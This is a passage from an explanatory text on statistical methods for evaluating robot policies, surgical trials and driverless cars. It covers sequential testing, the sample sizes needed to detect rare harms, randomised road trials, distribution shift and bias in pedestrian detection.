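A computer finds the strengths that best fit the recorded preferences and ranks the policies by them. If A beats B twice as often as it loses, and B does the same against C, their strengths are in the ratio 4:2:1, and the model predicts that A will beat C in 80% of comparisons, even if the two have never been compared. This is useful when evaluators can't compare every pair many times. Seven policies make 21 pairs, so 600 comparisons give an average of fewer than 30 per pair.

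Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) object in *AnyRank* that the method always produces a definite order but puts no limit on the chance that the order is wrong. In their experiments, such rankings had high error rates when data were limited. They are promoting a competing method, but the objection seems sound, since a sorted list doesn't show whether the strengths differ widely or hardly at all. Confidence intervals for the strengths would help. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), a benchmark that also ranks robot policies from human preferences, computes them, though such intervals are only approximate for small samples.

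More comparisons would reduce that uncertainty, but they wouldn't fix a mismatch between preference and average performance. Suppose policy A completes 60% of the task and policy B 50% in six comparisons out of ten, while in the other four A completes 10% and B 90%. Evaluators prefer A six times out of ten, so A ranks first however many comparisons they run, although on average B completes 66% of the task and A only 40%. A policy will also rank well above its rival if it is slightly tidier in 99 comparisons but breaks someone's finger in the hundredth. Ties can also hide harm. *RobotArena ∞* leaves them out when it fits the ranking, so a comparison in which both policies dropped a glass and the evaluator preferred neither would not affect the result.

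### Stopping when the results look good

Hardware rollouts are slow, so testers are tempted to check the results as they arrive, stop if the new policy is clearly ahead and otherwise run a few more. Like repeated checks on a driverless fleet, this makes false positives more common, because the gap between the policies' success rates varies by chance and each check is another opportunity for it to appear significant. Suppose two policies are equally good, and a tester compares them after every 10 rollouts of each, up to 50, using a test with a 5% false-positive rate. In the standard large-sample calculation, the chance that at least one of the five comparisons shows a significant difference is about 14%. With ten comparisons it is about 19%, and it would approach 100% if the tester continued indefinitely.

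A sequential test accounts in advance for repeated checks of the results. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents one called STEP. The tester first chooses a maximum number of rollouts and an acceptable false-positive rate. After each pair of rollouts, STEP uses rules fixed in advance to declare the new policy better, declare the old one better or continue, based on the number of pairs so far and each policy's successes. The rules spread the permitted 5% false-positive rate over the whole trial, so that large differences can end it early while some of the allowance remains for detecting smaller ones. If the evidence is still weak after the last rollout, the trial is inconclusive. In simulations and robot experiments, STEP needed up to 32% fewer rollouts than other sequential tests.

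STEP works with success and failure only. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend the idea to partial scores with a method called N-SCORE, which resembles a series of bets. The tester starts with an evidence score of $X_0 = 1$ and updates it after each pair of rollouts:

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\bigl[1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\bigr].$$

Here $r_{\text{new}}$ and $r_{\text{old}}$ are the two policies' results on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\xi$ is the size of the bet, also between 0 and 1, which depends only on earlier pairs. The tester declares the new policy better if the score ever reaches 20. If the new policy is no better, the score, which starts at 1, does not grow on average. A theorem about fair games then limits the chance of it ever reaching 20 to one in 20, however often the tester checks.

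With bets fixed at 0.5, each pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the score by 1.5, and each pair in which only the old one succeeds halves it. Eight wins in a row for the new policy raise the score to 25.6 and end the trial. With partial credit, a pair in which both policies fail still counts if one got further. If the new policy completes 90% of the task and the old one 60%, the score is multiplied by 1.15. N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer rollouts than tests with a fixed number of rollouts, and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that count only success or failure. These are the developers' best cases, and the savings shrink when two policies perform almost equally well.

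Testers who compare seven policies have 21 pairs to test. If they divide a 5% false-positive limit evenly among the pairs, each gets about 0.24% and needs much stronger evidence. AnyRank, a method from Badithela and colleagues, reassigns a pair's share to the undecided pairs once the test settles it. With three policies and equal shares, each pair starts with 1.67%. After one pair is settled, the other two have 2.5% each, and the last gets the full 5%. AnyRank also directs further rollouts to policies in undecided pairs. Testers can use simulator results to set the initial shares, as long as they do so before the first hardware rollout. A misleading simulator then wastes rollouts but doesn't make a wrong ranking more likely. On data from *RoboArena* and the Toyota study, among others, AnyRank needed up to 50% fewer hardware rollouts than other methods with a comparable guarantee. Testers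 can stop at any point and report the pairs settled so far.

Like a confidence interval, a sequential test covers only the conditions that the testers sampled.

### How many rollouts a difference in harm requires

For a trial of fixed size, a standard formula gives the number of rollouts each policy needs. If the true rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, with average $\bar p$, then for a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power

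$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

For success rates of 60% and 70%, the average is 65% and the top line comes to about 3.56. Dividing by $0.1^2$ gives 356 rollouts per policy. The same formula works for harm:

| Rates the trial has to tell apart | Rollouts per policy | Harmful events expected in the whole trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
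| 60% and 70% success | 356 | – |
| 1% and 2% harm | About 2,300 | About 70 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% harm | About 23,500 | About 70 |

When harm is rare and one policy causes it twice as often as the other, the formula reduces to roughly $23.5/p$, where $p$ is the lower rate. A harm that is ten times rarer therefore requires ten times as many rollouts. The last row requires about 47,000 rollouts for the two policies together, 26 times as many as the Toyota study ran on hardware. If each rollout took three minutes, including putting the objects back, one robot station would need more than a year of 40-hour weeks.

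The number of harmful events stays at about 70 in both cases, because the events provide nearly all the information. A laboratory can pay for that many broken cups, but no one could ethically run the trial if the events were injuries to people. Sequential tests don't remove this difficulty. With harm rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, about 997 of every thousand pairs of rollouts would leave N-SCORE's evidence score unchanged. If no harm occurred, the rule of three would still bound each policy's harm rate, but it wouldn't show a difference between them.

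Testers need fewer rollouts if they make dangerous situations more common. For example, if they put a dummy hand in the robot's way every time, and the two policies strike it in 10% and 20% of rollouts, about 200 rollouts per policy would be enough to detect the difference. The result would apply only to situations with a hand in the way, so to estimate the overall harm rate, testers would also need to know how often people reach into the robot's path.

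### Why the results say little about injury

The Toyota study was rigorous, but it did not measure safety. Its two published measures, success and task completion, would be the same even if the robot's knife had passed close to where a person might stand. The rubrics record some mishaps, such as dropping an object, but not how much harm each mishap could do.

The study's finding about distribution shift concerns robustness, which Gao and colleagues define as maintaining task performance under disturbances and changes. A more robust policy could cause more harm, for example if it kept working in clutter where a less robust one would have stalled.

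In the TRI LBM Team's set-up, a separate controller turned the policy's outputs into joint movements and handled collision avoidance, so even a careful count of collisions would have measured the policy and the controller together. That is the right measure for someone deciding whether to use that robot, but the result would not apply to the same policy on a robot without such a controller.

Tests of safety rules, such as ManiGuard, come closer to measuring harm, but a count of violations does not measure how severe an injury would have been. Existing statistical methods could account for severity. N-SCORE, for example, accepts any score with fixed limits, so a tester could rate each rollout from 0 for no harm to 1 for a serious injury to a dummy, and compare the averages. Some results would then depend on the choice of scale. If a scratched worktop scores 0.1, a policy that scratches it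 in half its rollouts averages 0.05. A policy that seriously injures the dummy once in 25 rollouts averages 0.04, so it appears safer unless the testers also report the number of events at each level of severity.

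## Randomised trials on roads and in operating theatres

Two surgeons can't perform the same operation on the same patient, so trials involving people give each treatment to a different group, with people assigned at random to make the groups comparable.

When someone chooses who gets which treatment, the reasons for the choice can affect the result. A surgeon may reserve a new technique for small tumours, and a robotaxi company may start in cities with wide streets and little snow. Researchers can adjust for tumour size or snowfall if they have the records, but not for a cause that nobody measured. Random assignment doesn't depend on any of these causes, so on average it spreads them evenly between the groups. Some imbalance remains by chance, and the confidence interval allows for it.

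### An unexpected harm in cancer surgery

Surgeons often treat early cervical cancer with a radical hysterectomy, which removes the uterus, the cervix and some surrounding tissue. They can open the abdomen or use a minimally invasive method, working through small cuts with a camera and long instruments. The surgeon holds these instruments in laparoscopy and controls them from a console in robot-assisted surgery, where the robot does not act autonomously.

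*Radical Hysterectomy for Early Stage Cervical Cancer*, a review of the evidence, reports that studies of past patients suggested the minimally invasive method improved recovery without making the cancer more likely to return, and that European guidelines favoured it in 2018. But in those studies, doctors had chosen which operation each patient had.

The LACC trial (Laparoscopic Approach to Cervical Cancer) randomly assigned women to minimally invasive or abdominal surgery. Ramirez, Frumovitz and colleagues (2018), in *Minimally invasive versus abdominal radical hysterectomy for cervical cancer*, tested whether the minimally invasive method, the newer of the two, was at least not much worse. They compared disease-free survival, the share of women alive without a recurrence after 4.5 years. The newer method would pass if the 95% confidence interval ruled out a shortfall of more than 7.2 percentage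 points. The interval for the shortfall ran from 4.7 to 16.4 points, so the newer method had clearly done worse.

| | Minimally invasive | Open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women assigned | 319 | 312 |
| Disease-free survival at 4.5 years, first report | 86.0% | 96.5% |
| Recurrences, first report | 27 | 7 |
| Deaths, first report | 19 | 3 |
| Recurrences, full follow-up | 37 | 11 |
| Deaths, full follow-up | 28 | 10 |

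The LACC trial closed in 2017, before reaching its planned 740 patients, because the committee monitoring its safety data saw more deaths in one group than in the other (Salehi and Falconer, 2025, *Final survival analysis from the LACC trial defines the current standard*).

Other researchers found the same harm without randomising anyone. The Swaddle's *Minimally Invasive Surgeries For Early Stage Cervical Cancer Have Lower Survival Rate* describes an analysis of 2,461 women in a US cancer database. Within four years, 9.1% of those who had minimally invasive surgery had died, compared with 5.3% of those who had open surgery. Researchers can therefore detect such a harm from observational data, but earlier studies of past patients had missed it, and later ones disagreed.

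Critics of LACC have focused on the surgeons' skill. To take part, surgeons had to document ten minimally invasive operations, but nobody assessed their open surgery in the same way. *The role of minimally invasive radical hysterectomy for cervical cancer*, a joint statement by European societies for keyhole and robotic surgery, also points out that all the recurrences in the first report came from 14 of the 33 hospitals. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if 34 recurrences were spread randomly across 33 equal-sized hospitals, about 12 hospitals would have none, and more would have none if some treated only a few patients.

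LACC says very little about robots in particular. Of the women who had minimally invasive surgery as assigned, only 15.6% had a robot-assisted operation.

### Waymo's record as a clinical trial

Writing in the *New York Times* in December 2025, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin compared driverless cars to a treatment in a medical trial. *AI vs. Human Drivers* (Schneier, 2025) quotes him as saying that researchers stop a trial early when it causes unexpected harm, or when the treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving other patients a placebo. Slotkin thinks the robotaxi company Waymo has reached that second point, because its cars have driven about 100 million miles without a human driver and had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. More than 39,000 Americans died on the roads in the previous year, so if he is right, each year of delay would mean many avoidable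 deaths.

The most obvious objection is that there was no randomisation. In CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles*, Michael Barnard replies that the cars drove in a few cities under limited conditions, and that it is too early to call the trial complete. The size of the claimed effect makes the lack of randomisation less of a problem. In an interview for New Hampshire Public Radio's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025), Slotkin cited reductions of more than 90% in some of the worst kinds of crash. Unmeasured causes would have to make the human drivers' miles ten times as dangerous to explain away a 90% reduction. That seems unlikely if the comparison already matches the cities and types of road, though such causes could easily produce a false reduction of 20%.

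Medical researchers also decide in advance when they may stop a trial early. One common rule allows this only if a difference as large as the one observed would occur less than once in a thousand trials of equally good treatments. A committee independent of the manufacturer usually checks the results. Waymo's record has no such stopping rule, and the company itself published the data. Early results also tend to overstate differences, because a trial is most likely to stop when chance has widened the gap. In LACC, the first report put the death rate after minimally invasive surgery at 6 times the rate after open surgery. With full follow-up, the ratio fell to 2.7, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 5.6, which still indicated harm.

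Barnard notes that Waymo's record is still too short to support any firm conclusion about deaths. Slotkin said in the interview that the deaths in crashes involving Waymo cars were not the cars' fault. A clinical trial would normally count deaths from any cause in both groups, because researchers' judgements about blame can be biased.

Waymo also keeps changing its software, whereas a drug stays the same during its trial. The company issued a recall to update its cars' software after they illegally passed stopped school buses. Slotkin sees this as an advantage, because one update can correct every car while human drivers go on passing school buses. But an update also makes the miles driven before it less informative about the cars now on the road.

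Unlike patients in a trial, pedestrians near a robotaxi do not give consent. Schneier quotes a *Driving Intelligence* author who finds it odd that companies continue road tests after deaths that would have halted a drug trial. The comparison is wrong about how trials stop, because a monitoring committee looks at the difference between the groups, and three women in LACC's open-surgery group had also died by the first report. The comparison is stronger on oversight. Pedestrians don't consent to human drivers either, but a drug company needs an ethics committee's approval before it exposes anyone to a new risk.

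### What to assign at random

A ride-hailing app that offers both driverless and human-driven cars could assign each ride request at random. The two groups of rides would then have similar starting points, destinations, times of day and weather. Researchers would have to compare crashes per ride rather than per kilometre, because the automated driving system may choose a longer route to avoid motorways, and that choice is part of what they are testing. They would also have to include crashes on the way to each pick-up. If some riders refused a driverless car, their rides would stay in the driverless group for the analysis, because moving them would let riders choose their own group.

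This design is vulnerable to interference, which occurs when the treatment of one case affects the outcome of another. A driverless car that keeps to the speed limit also slows the cars behind it, including those in the human-driven group. A driverless car that brakes without reason may cause a crash between two other cars, which the trial would not count. Slotkin suggested in the interview that driverless cars may bring benefits out of proportion to their numbers, and gave the made-up example of 30% of cars preventing 40% of deaths. If so, a trial of ride requests would underestimate the benefit, because both groups would use the safer roads.

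To measure effects on everyone, researchers could randomise whole zones or cities and count all serious crashes in them, including those between a human driver and a cyclist. Interference would then matter mainly at the borders. But they would have far fewer units to randomise, and a few cities can differ a lot by chance. Consent would also be harder to get, because residents can't opt out of the traffic. Ethics committees sometimes waive individual consent for trials that randomise whole towns or hospitals, but usually only if the added risk is small.

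A staggered introduction is easier to arrange. A company that plans to enter 12 cities over two years could draw the order by lot, and each month researchers would compare the cities that already had driverless cars with those still waiting. Every city would eventually get the service, and each would provide figures from before the cars arrived. The company could not choose to start with the easiest cities. Later cities would also start with newer software, so the result would be an average over many versions.

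A company can also randomise the release of an update, so that some cars get the new version while others keep the old one for a few weeks. Engineers call this an A/B test. It costs little, but it compares the system only with its predecessor, not with human drivers. Carmakers have run some A/B tests on ordinary cars. In *Size matters?*, Liu, Mattos and colleagues (2021) tested energy-management software on 28 cars leased to a carmaker's employees. With so few cars, random assignment can easily produce unbalanced groups. If 14 of the cars made mostly short trips, there would be about a one-in-four chance that one of two equal groups would get at least nine of them.

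The researchers therefore spent 20 weeks recording how people used the cars, generated 1,000 random splits and kept the one whose groups matched best on six measures of use. They then switched 14 cars to the new settings for two weeks. This matching protects against imbalance in the six measures, but with 14 cars per group, the groups could still differ in something unmeasured that affects the results. The trial did not measure safety. *An architecture for enabling A/B experiments in automotive embedded software* (2021) describes the systems needed to run such tests on larger fleets and reports on practice at two other automotive companies.

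### How many miles a road trial would need

Suppose human drivers in the trial area have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. Let $\lambda_0$ be that rate and $\lambda_1$ the rate for driverless cars. If crashes are independent, a trial with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power needs the following number of miles in each group:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.842)^2\,(\lambda_0 + \lambda_1)}{(\lambda_0 - \lambda_1)^2}.$$

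| True reduction | Miles per group | Serious-injury crashes expected in the whole trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.7 billion | About 640 |
| 50% | 220 million | About 70 |
| 80% | 70 million | About 18 |

The first row is nearly three times what RAND's formula gives, because that formula assumes the human rate is known and tests in one direction only. The last row is approximate, since the formula is less accurate with so few crashes, but an exact test needs fewer than 100 million miles per group. A fleet of 2,500 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover 70 million miles in about seven weeks and 1.7 billion in about three years. If driverless cars prevent most serious crashes, a large fleet could drive enough miles for a randomised trial.

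These figures assume that every ride goes as assigned. If a fifth of the riders in the driverless group insisted on a human driver, an 80% reduction would shrink to 64%, and the required mileage would rise from 70 million to about 124 million per group.

Zones are much more demanding. If driverless cars replaced 5% of a zone's traffic and had 80% fewer serious crashes, the zone's total would fall by only 4%. Detecting that would take about 46 billion miles of traffic in each group, of which 2.3 billion in the treated zones would be driverless. Zones also differ in how dangerous they are to begin with. If their true crash rates vary by a fraction $k$ around the average, each group needs more than

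$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.842)^2\,k^2\,(\lambda_0^2 + \lambda_1^2)}{(\lambda_0 - \lambda_1)^2}$$

zones, however long the trial lasts. With $k$ at 25%, that is about 590 zones per group. If researchers used past crash records to match similar zones and so reduced the unexplained variation to 5%, about 25 would be enough, though they would still need the 46 billion miles.

Software versions are the hardest to compare on serious injuries. If the current version already has 80% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, showing that an update cuts the remaining crashes by 20% takes 8.4 billion miles per version. A company would have to measure something more common, such as hard braking or minor collisions, and assume that it correlates with serious harm.

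A recent surgical trial shows how such an assumption can fail. RACER-Knee compared conventional knee replacement with surgery assisted by a surgeon-controlled robotic arm. Infobae's *La cirugía de reemplazo de rodilla asistida por robots no es mejor* (2026) reports that 33 surgeons at ten British hospitals operated on 339 patients. The robot-assisted operations were more precise, but a year later the two groups had similar pain, mobility and recovery. Serious side effects were no more common with the robot. According to SciTechDaily's *World's Largest Trial of Robotic Knee Surgery Delivers a Surprising Result*, the trial was double-blind, and the robot's manufacturer, Stryker, helped to fund it.

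### When to run the trial

Surgeons have a framework for deciding when a new procedure is ready for a randomised trial. A group of surgeons and research specialists published it in *The Lancet* in 2009 under the name IDEAL, for its five stages:

- **Idea:** a surgeon tries the procedure on one patient or a few and reports what happened.
- **Development:** a small team refines it and records every change.
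- **Exploration:** more surgeons learn it, while researchers track how quickly their results improve and agree on what a trial should measure.
- **Assessment:** researchers compare it with the existing treatment, usually in a randomised trial.
- **Long-term study:** registries look for rare or late harms.

The order matters because a trial that starts too early tests a procedure that is still changing, performed by surgeons who are still learning it. If it starts too late, surgeons and patients have already made up their minds. Salehi and Falconer add that surgeons must stay good at the old operation, or the comparison will be unfair. LACC took nine years to recruit patients, and by the end robot-assisted surgery had become the usual minimally invasive method in the field. Driverless cars have the same timing problem. Waymo's record comes from monitored use, which under IDEAL comes before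 and after the randomised trial but does not replace it.

Salehi and Falconer argue that 48 recurrences are too few to justify abandoning an established technique. They help run RACC, a European trial of robot-assisted surgery against open surgery, and Falconer has financial ties to the company Surgical Science. The full LACC results put the rate of recurrence or death from the cancer at 2.0 to 7.6 times the rate after open surgery, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Salehi and Falconer still have a reasonable case for repeating the trial, because LACC included few robot-assisted operations.

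RACC assigned 900 women with cervical cancer to robot-assisted or open surgery and published its first results in October 2026, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Similar recovery after robot-assisted and open surgery for cervical cancer* (2026). Origo's *Valóban jobban járnak a betegek a robotműtéttel?* (2026) reports complications during 5.7% of the robot-assisted operations and 10% of the open ones, though most of the difference came from less serious events. Within 30 days, the rates were almost equal, at 33.4% and 34.8%. These results don't show whether robot-assisted surgery is safe for cancer patients. LACC also found no difference in complications over the first six months, and the harm it found appeared later, in recurrences and deaths. RACC's main measure, survival without a recurrence after five years, has not yet been reported. Leitao and Walker (2025), in *ROCC/GOG-3043*,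 describe a similar trial that compares disease-free survival after three years.

Surgeons steered the robots in all of these trials. Surgical robots that run on learned policies are at a much earlier stage. One of them, SRT-H, was developed by a team led by Johns Hopkins University researchers. One of its neural networks uses camera images to choose the next step, such as placing a clip, and outputs it as an instruction in plain language. Another turns that instruction into movements. In tests published in 2025, SRT-H carried out part of the operation to remove a gallbladder, clipping and cutting the duct and artery. It did this on eight gallbladders without a human taking over. The gallbladders came from dead pigs, so they neither bled nor moved with a patient's breathing. Even for such tissue, eight successes in eight attempts are consistent with a failure rate of up to 31%.

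## Changed conditions and unequal risk

A failure rate is an average over the conditions of the test. If some of those conditions become more common, the average changes even though the machine does not. Suppose a delivery robot fails in 0.1% of its daytime rollouts and 2% of its night rollouts, and that 5% of its work is at night. Its overall failure rate is

$$0.95 \times 0.1\% + 0.05 \times 2\% = 0.195\%.$$

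The operator then wins a contract that raises the night share to 40%. The failure rate becomes 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 2% = 0.86%, more than four times as high. The original test result was accurate only for the original mix. Even before the change, each night rollout was 20 times as likely to fail as a daytime one, so the average understated the failure rate for people who mostly encountered the robot at night.

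### Correcting for a known change

If the operator knows the new mix, the old test results can still be useful. Let $p(c)$ be the share of test rollouts under condition $c$, and $q(c)$ the share in the new work. For $n$ test rollouts, let $y_i$ be 1 if rollout $i$ failed and 0 if it didn't. The estimated new failure rate is

$$\hat R_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{q(c_i)}{p(c_i)}\,y_i.$$

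Each night failure now counts 8 times (0.40/0.05) and each daytime failure 0.63 times. The weights also magnify random error. If the test had 10,000 rollouts, only 500 were at night, and about ten of those failed. The confidence interval for the night rate runs from 1.1 to 3.6%, so the new overall rate could be about 0.5 to 1.5%, even if the daytime rate is known exactly.

Reweighting assumes that the failure rate within each condition stays the same. If the night tests took place under street lamps and the new contract is for an unlit yard, the 2% figure may not apply.

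For a condition that was never tested, $p(c)$ is zero and the formula can't be used. Suppose a tenth of the new work is in snow, which the test didn't include, and the robot fails in 0.86% of the rest. The overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.77%, if the robot never fails in snow, to 10.8%, if it always does.

### A limit for unknown changes

Often the operator doesn't know how the mix will change. A general bound still applies:

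$$R_{\text{new}} \le R_{\text{old}} + \mathrm{TV}(p,q), \qquad \mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c |p(c)-q(c)|.$$

The second term is the total variation distance between the two mixes. It is the share of rollouts that would have to move to a different condition to turn one mix into the other, so it is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes that share no conditions. In the example, 35% of rollouts move from day to night. In the worst case, all of these would have succeeded by day but fail at night, which adds 35 percentage points to the failure rate.

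The bound is therefore about 35.2%, roughly 40 times the true new rate. To guarantee a rate below 1%, the operator would need to know that fewer than one rollout in 100 will change conditions. If each camera image counts as a separate condition, a slightly different camera could produce images that never occurred in the test. The distance would then be close to 1, and the bound would be useless.

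A tester who knows the range of possible failure rates can tighten the bound. If no condition has a rate below 0.1% or above 2%, the tester can multiply the distance by the difference, 1.9 percentage points, which lowers the bound to 0.86%. But that range is hard to know for untested conditions.

### Evaluating the worst part of the test

Distributionally robust evaluation measures how a machine performs under the least favourable mix within some stated range. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, set the range by group size. They look for the highest average error in any group that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the test population. If $r(t)$ is the failure rate of the rollouts ranked a share $t$ of the way down from the worst conditions, the answer is the average over the worst part:

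$$W_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha r(t)\,dt.$$

For the delivery robot, the worst 5% of rollouts are the night ones, which fail 2% of the time. The worst eighth consists of all the night rollouts and some daytime ones, and 0.86% of them fail. The failure rate under the new contract is the same, because night rollouts make up 40% of both. A tester who had measured the failure rate of the worst eighth would have got the right figure for the contract without foreseeing it.

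The calculation also works in reverse. If the operator can accept a failure rate of 0.5%, every group that makes up at least 24% of the rollouts meets that limit, but some smaller groups don't. Li, Namkoong and Xia call the 24% threshold a certificate of robustness, and a smaller threshold is better.

One advantage is that testers don't have to name the groups in advance. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) explains that when testers name the groups and allow any mix of them, the worst mix consists entirely of the group for which the model performs worst. Relying on named groups can miss people who are at risk because of a combination of characteristics. In data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, a model's error varied considerably between combinations of age and race, but less when age and race were considered separately.

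Li, Namkoong and Xia find such combinations by using part of the data to predict the error from chosen characteristics. They then average the worst predictions on the rest of the data and correct for errors in the predictions. The result depends on which characteristics they choose. If they included the outcome itself, the robot's worst 5% would contain every failure, and the failure rate in that 5% would be 3.9% instead of 2%. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) describes a way to make the worst case less extreme by holding part of the mix of conditions fixed. For example, a tester could let the lighting vary while keeping the same mix of streets. Neither method can show how the robot performs in snow if the test included no snow.

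### How subgroup results mislead

Testers more often choose the groups themselves and call them slices. A slice might be all images taken at night, all children, or all pedestrians partly hidden by parked cars. The choice usually reflects known hazards, legal protections and the labels available in the data.

Many slices of test data are too small to give reliable results. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) compared how well software detected pedestrians with lighter and darker skin. One of its test sets had only 100 people in the darker-skinned group, 15 of them in night images. By a cautious calculation, confirming a five-point gap would have required about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned pedestrians.

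Testing many slices makes false positives more common. With 20 independent slices and a 5% false positive rate for each, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Large samples make even trivial gaps statistically significant, so testers need to report how large a gap is as well as whether it is significant.

*LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides examples of both problems. The researchers wrote descriptions of 3,157 real street scenes with a pedestrian about to cross, added a detail about the pedestrian, and asked language models whether the car should stop. The 13 disability labels form 78 pairs, so about four pairs would show statistically significant differences by chance alone. For GPT-4o, some significant differences between religions were only about half a percentage point.

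Other gaps were far too large to be due to chance. The model Qwen-3 chose to stop for 92% of pedestrians whose gender was not given, 61% of those described as female, and 10% of those described as paralysed. All four models stopped less often for paralysed pedestrians, though Llama-3.1 still stopped for 95% of them. These were general-purpose models reading text, and three of the four were small, so the results don't show how any car on the road behaves. But they suggest that developers who use such models to make driving decisions should test for such gaps.

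### What the RISC protocol found

In *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (August 2026), Fabian Hüger of the automotive software company CARIAD proposed a way to decide which slices to examine when time is short. Hüger asked a language model to list hazards for pedestrian detection, then kept only those that simple software could identify. Each slice got a weight based on how serious it would be to miss a pedestrian, how common the condition is, how hard detection is, and how likely people are to trust the system too much. Pedestrians near vehicles got the highest weight, 0.23, and night scenes got 0.19. An image's risk score is the sum of the weights of its slices.

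Hüger scored 1,000 street images and compared three ways of choosing 200 for close examination.

| How the 200 images were chosen | Images with a "critical failure" | Pedestrians missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 34.0% | 95.5% |
| By simple hand-written rules | 35.0% | 94.7% |
| By highest risk score | 98.5% | 87.3% |

Most of the rise from 34.0% to 98.5% comes from how a critical failure is defined. An image counts only if the detector missed a pedestrian and the image belongs to at least one risk slice. Of the 1,000 images, 634 belonged to no slice, so a random sample would score only about 37% on average even if the detector had missed a pedestrian in every image that did. The actual score of 34.0% was close to that. The images with the highest risk scores all belonged to at least one slice. The percentages also don't measure what share of all failures each method found.

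The small detector missed nearly every pedestrian, so almost any image with pedestrians would contain a failure. More worryingly, the software used the detector's own output to identify small pedestrians, crowds and people near vehicles. If the detector overlooked everyone in an image, the image got none of those tags and usually scored zero. The method could therefore miss some of the worst failures. Hüger acknowledges the overlap between tagging and testing, and says the figures do not estimate the detector's reliability.

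The more useful part of RISC is probably its rule that testers must report when they have too little data on a dangerous condition. Only two of the 1,000 images were classed as night scenes. Both were in the high-risk selection, but two images are too few to show much about how the detector works in the dark.

### Which pedestrians detectors miss

Researchers usually count a pedestrian as detected if the box drawn by the software overlaps enough with one drawn by a person. The overlap is the area the boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. In tests by Wilson and colleagues, the gap in scores between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned pedestrians depended heavily on how much overlap was required. At 75%, eight detectors had an average precision (a score that reflects both missed people and false detections) of 67.1% for lighter-skinned pedestrians and 55.9% for darker-skinned ones.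 At 50%, the scores were 92.0% and 91.4%. The software apparently found both groups about equally well, but drew less accurate boxes around people with darker skin. A poor box could distort the estimate of someone's position, though that is less serious than missing the person altogether.

A later study, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), initially reported that eight detectors missed darker-skinned pedestrians more often, by 7.52 percentage points. The result became well known, and the press repeated the figure, for example in The Engineer's *age and race biases found in autonomous vehicle pedestrian detection systems*. The final version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, no longer supports this result. The average gap was 0.44 points in the other direction, which was not significant. Three detectors did have a significant gap, and all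 three missed lighter-skinned people more often.

The final version's results for children are much more troubling. The table gives the average share of pedestrians that the eight detectors missed.

| Group | Day | Night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

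The skin-tone figures come from only one of the four image collections, so they are not comparable with the other rows. Across day and night, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. Better detectors missed fewer people in both groups, but the gap between the groups was proportionally larger. Faster R-CNN, for example, missed 26.1% of children and 5.2% of adults. Li, Sarro and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children more often because children take up less of the image. The night figure is less certain because it is based on only about 70 children.

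Newer studies have not found a large skin-tone gap. In *FACET* (2023), a benchmark of labelled photographs, one detector found 99.0% of people with the lightest skin and 98.2% of those with the darkest when its box had to overlap the labelled box by at least 50%. At 75% overlap, the gap widened to about three points, which is similar to the pattern Wilson and colleagues saw, but weaker. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports that a more recent detector, YOLO11, did slightly better on darker skin. That study did not test children separately, so the age gap remains the better-supported finding but still needs checking on current software.

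A pedestrian's body position also affects detection. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors, including versions of the newer YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians in European cities. The detectors were more likely to miss people seen from the side, the usual view from a car of someone crossing the road. They also missed people more often when the legs were hidden than when the head was. At the same confidence setting, the miss rate rose by about 9 percentage points for the best detector and 32 for one of the weaker ones when the left ankle was hidden.

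A gap in detection measured in one place may not hold in another. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which used photographs and a driving simulator, found that detection also depended on the weather, people's distance from the car and the mix of people in the scene. All these studies tested research software on single images. A commercial driverless car takes many images per second and may also use laser scanners and radar, so it has more chances to detect someone. But software that misses a child because the child looks small may keep missing the child until the car is close.

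### Which changes to test a robot on

A general-purpose robot could meet so many changes that testers need some way to organise them. Robotics researchers have mostly made their own lists, which makes results hard to compare. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, propose a shared list called STAR-Gen. It starts from a basic task, such as putting a carrot on a plate, and classifies each change by what it affects:

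- **Visual** changes alter what the camera sees, such as the colour of the sink.
- **Semantic** changes alter the instruction, for example to "put the orange object on the plate".
- **Behavioural** changes alter the movements needed, for example because the carrot is heavier.

A change can belong to more than one category. Moving the carrot, for instance, changes both the image and the movement the robot must make. STAR-Gen lists 22 narrower types of change within the categories and their combinations.

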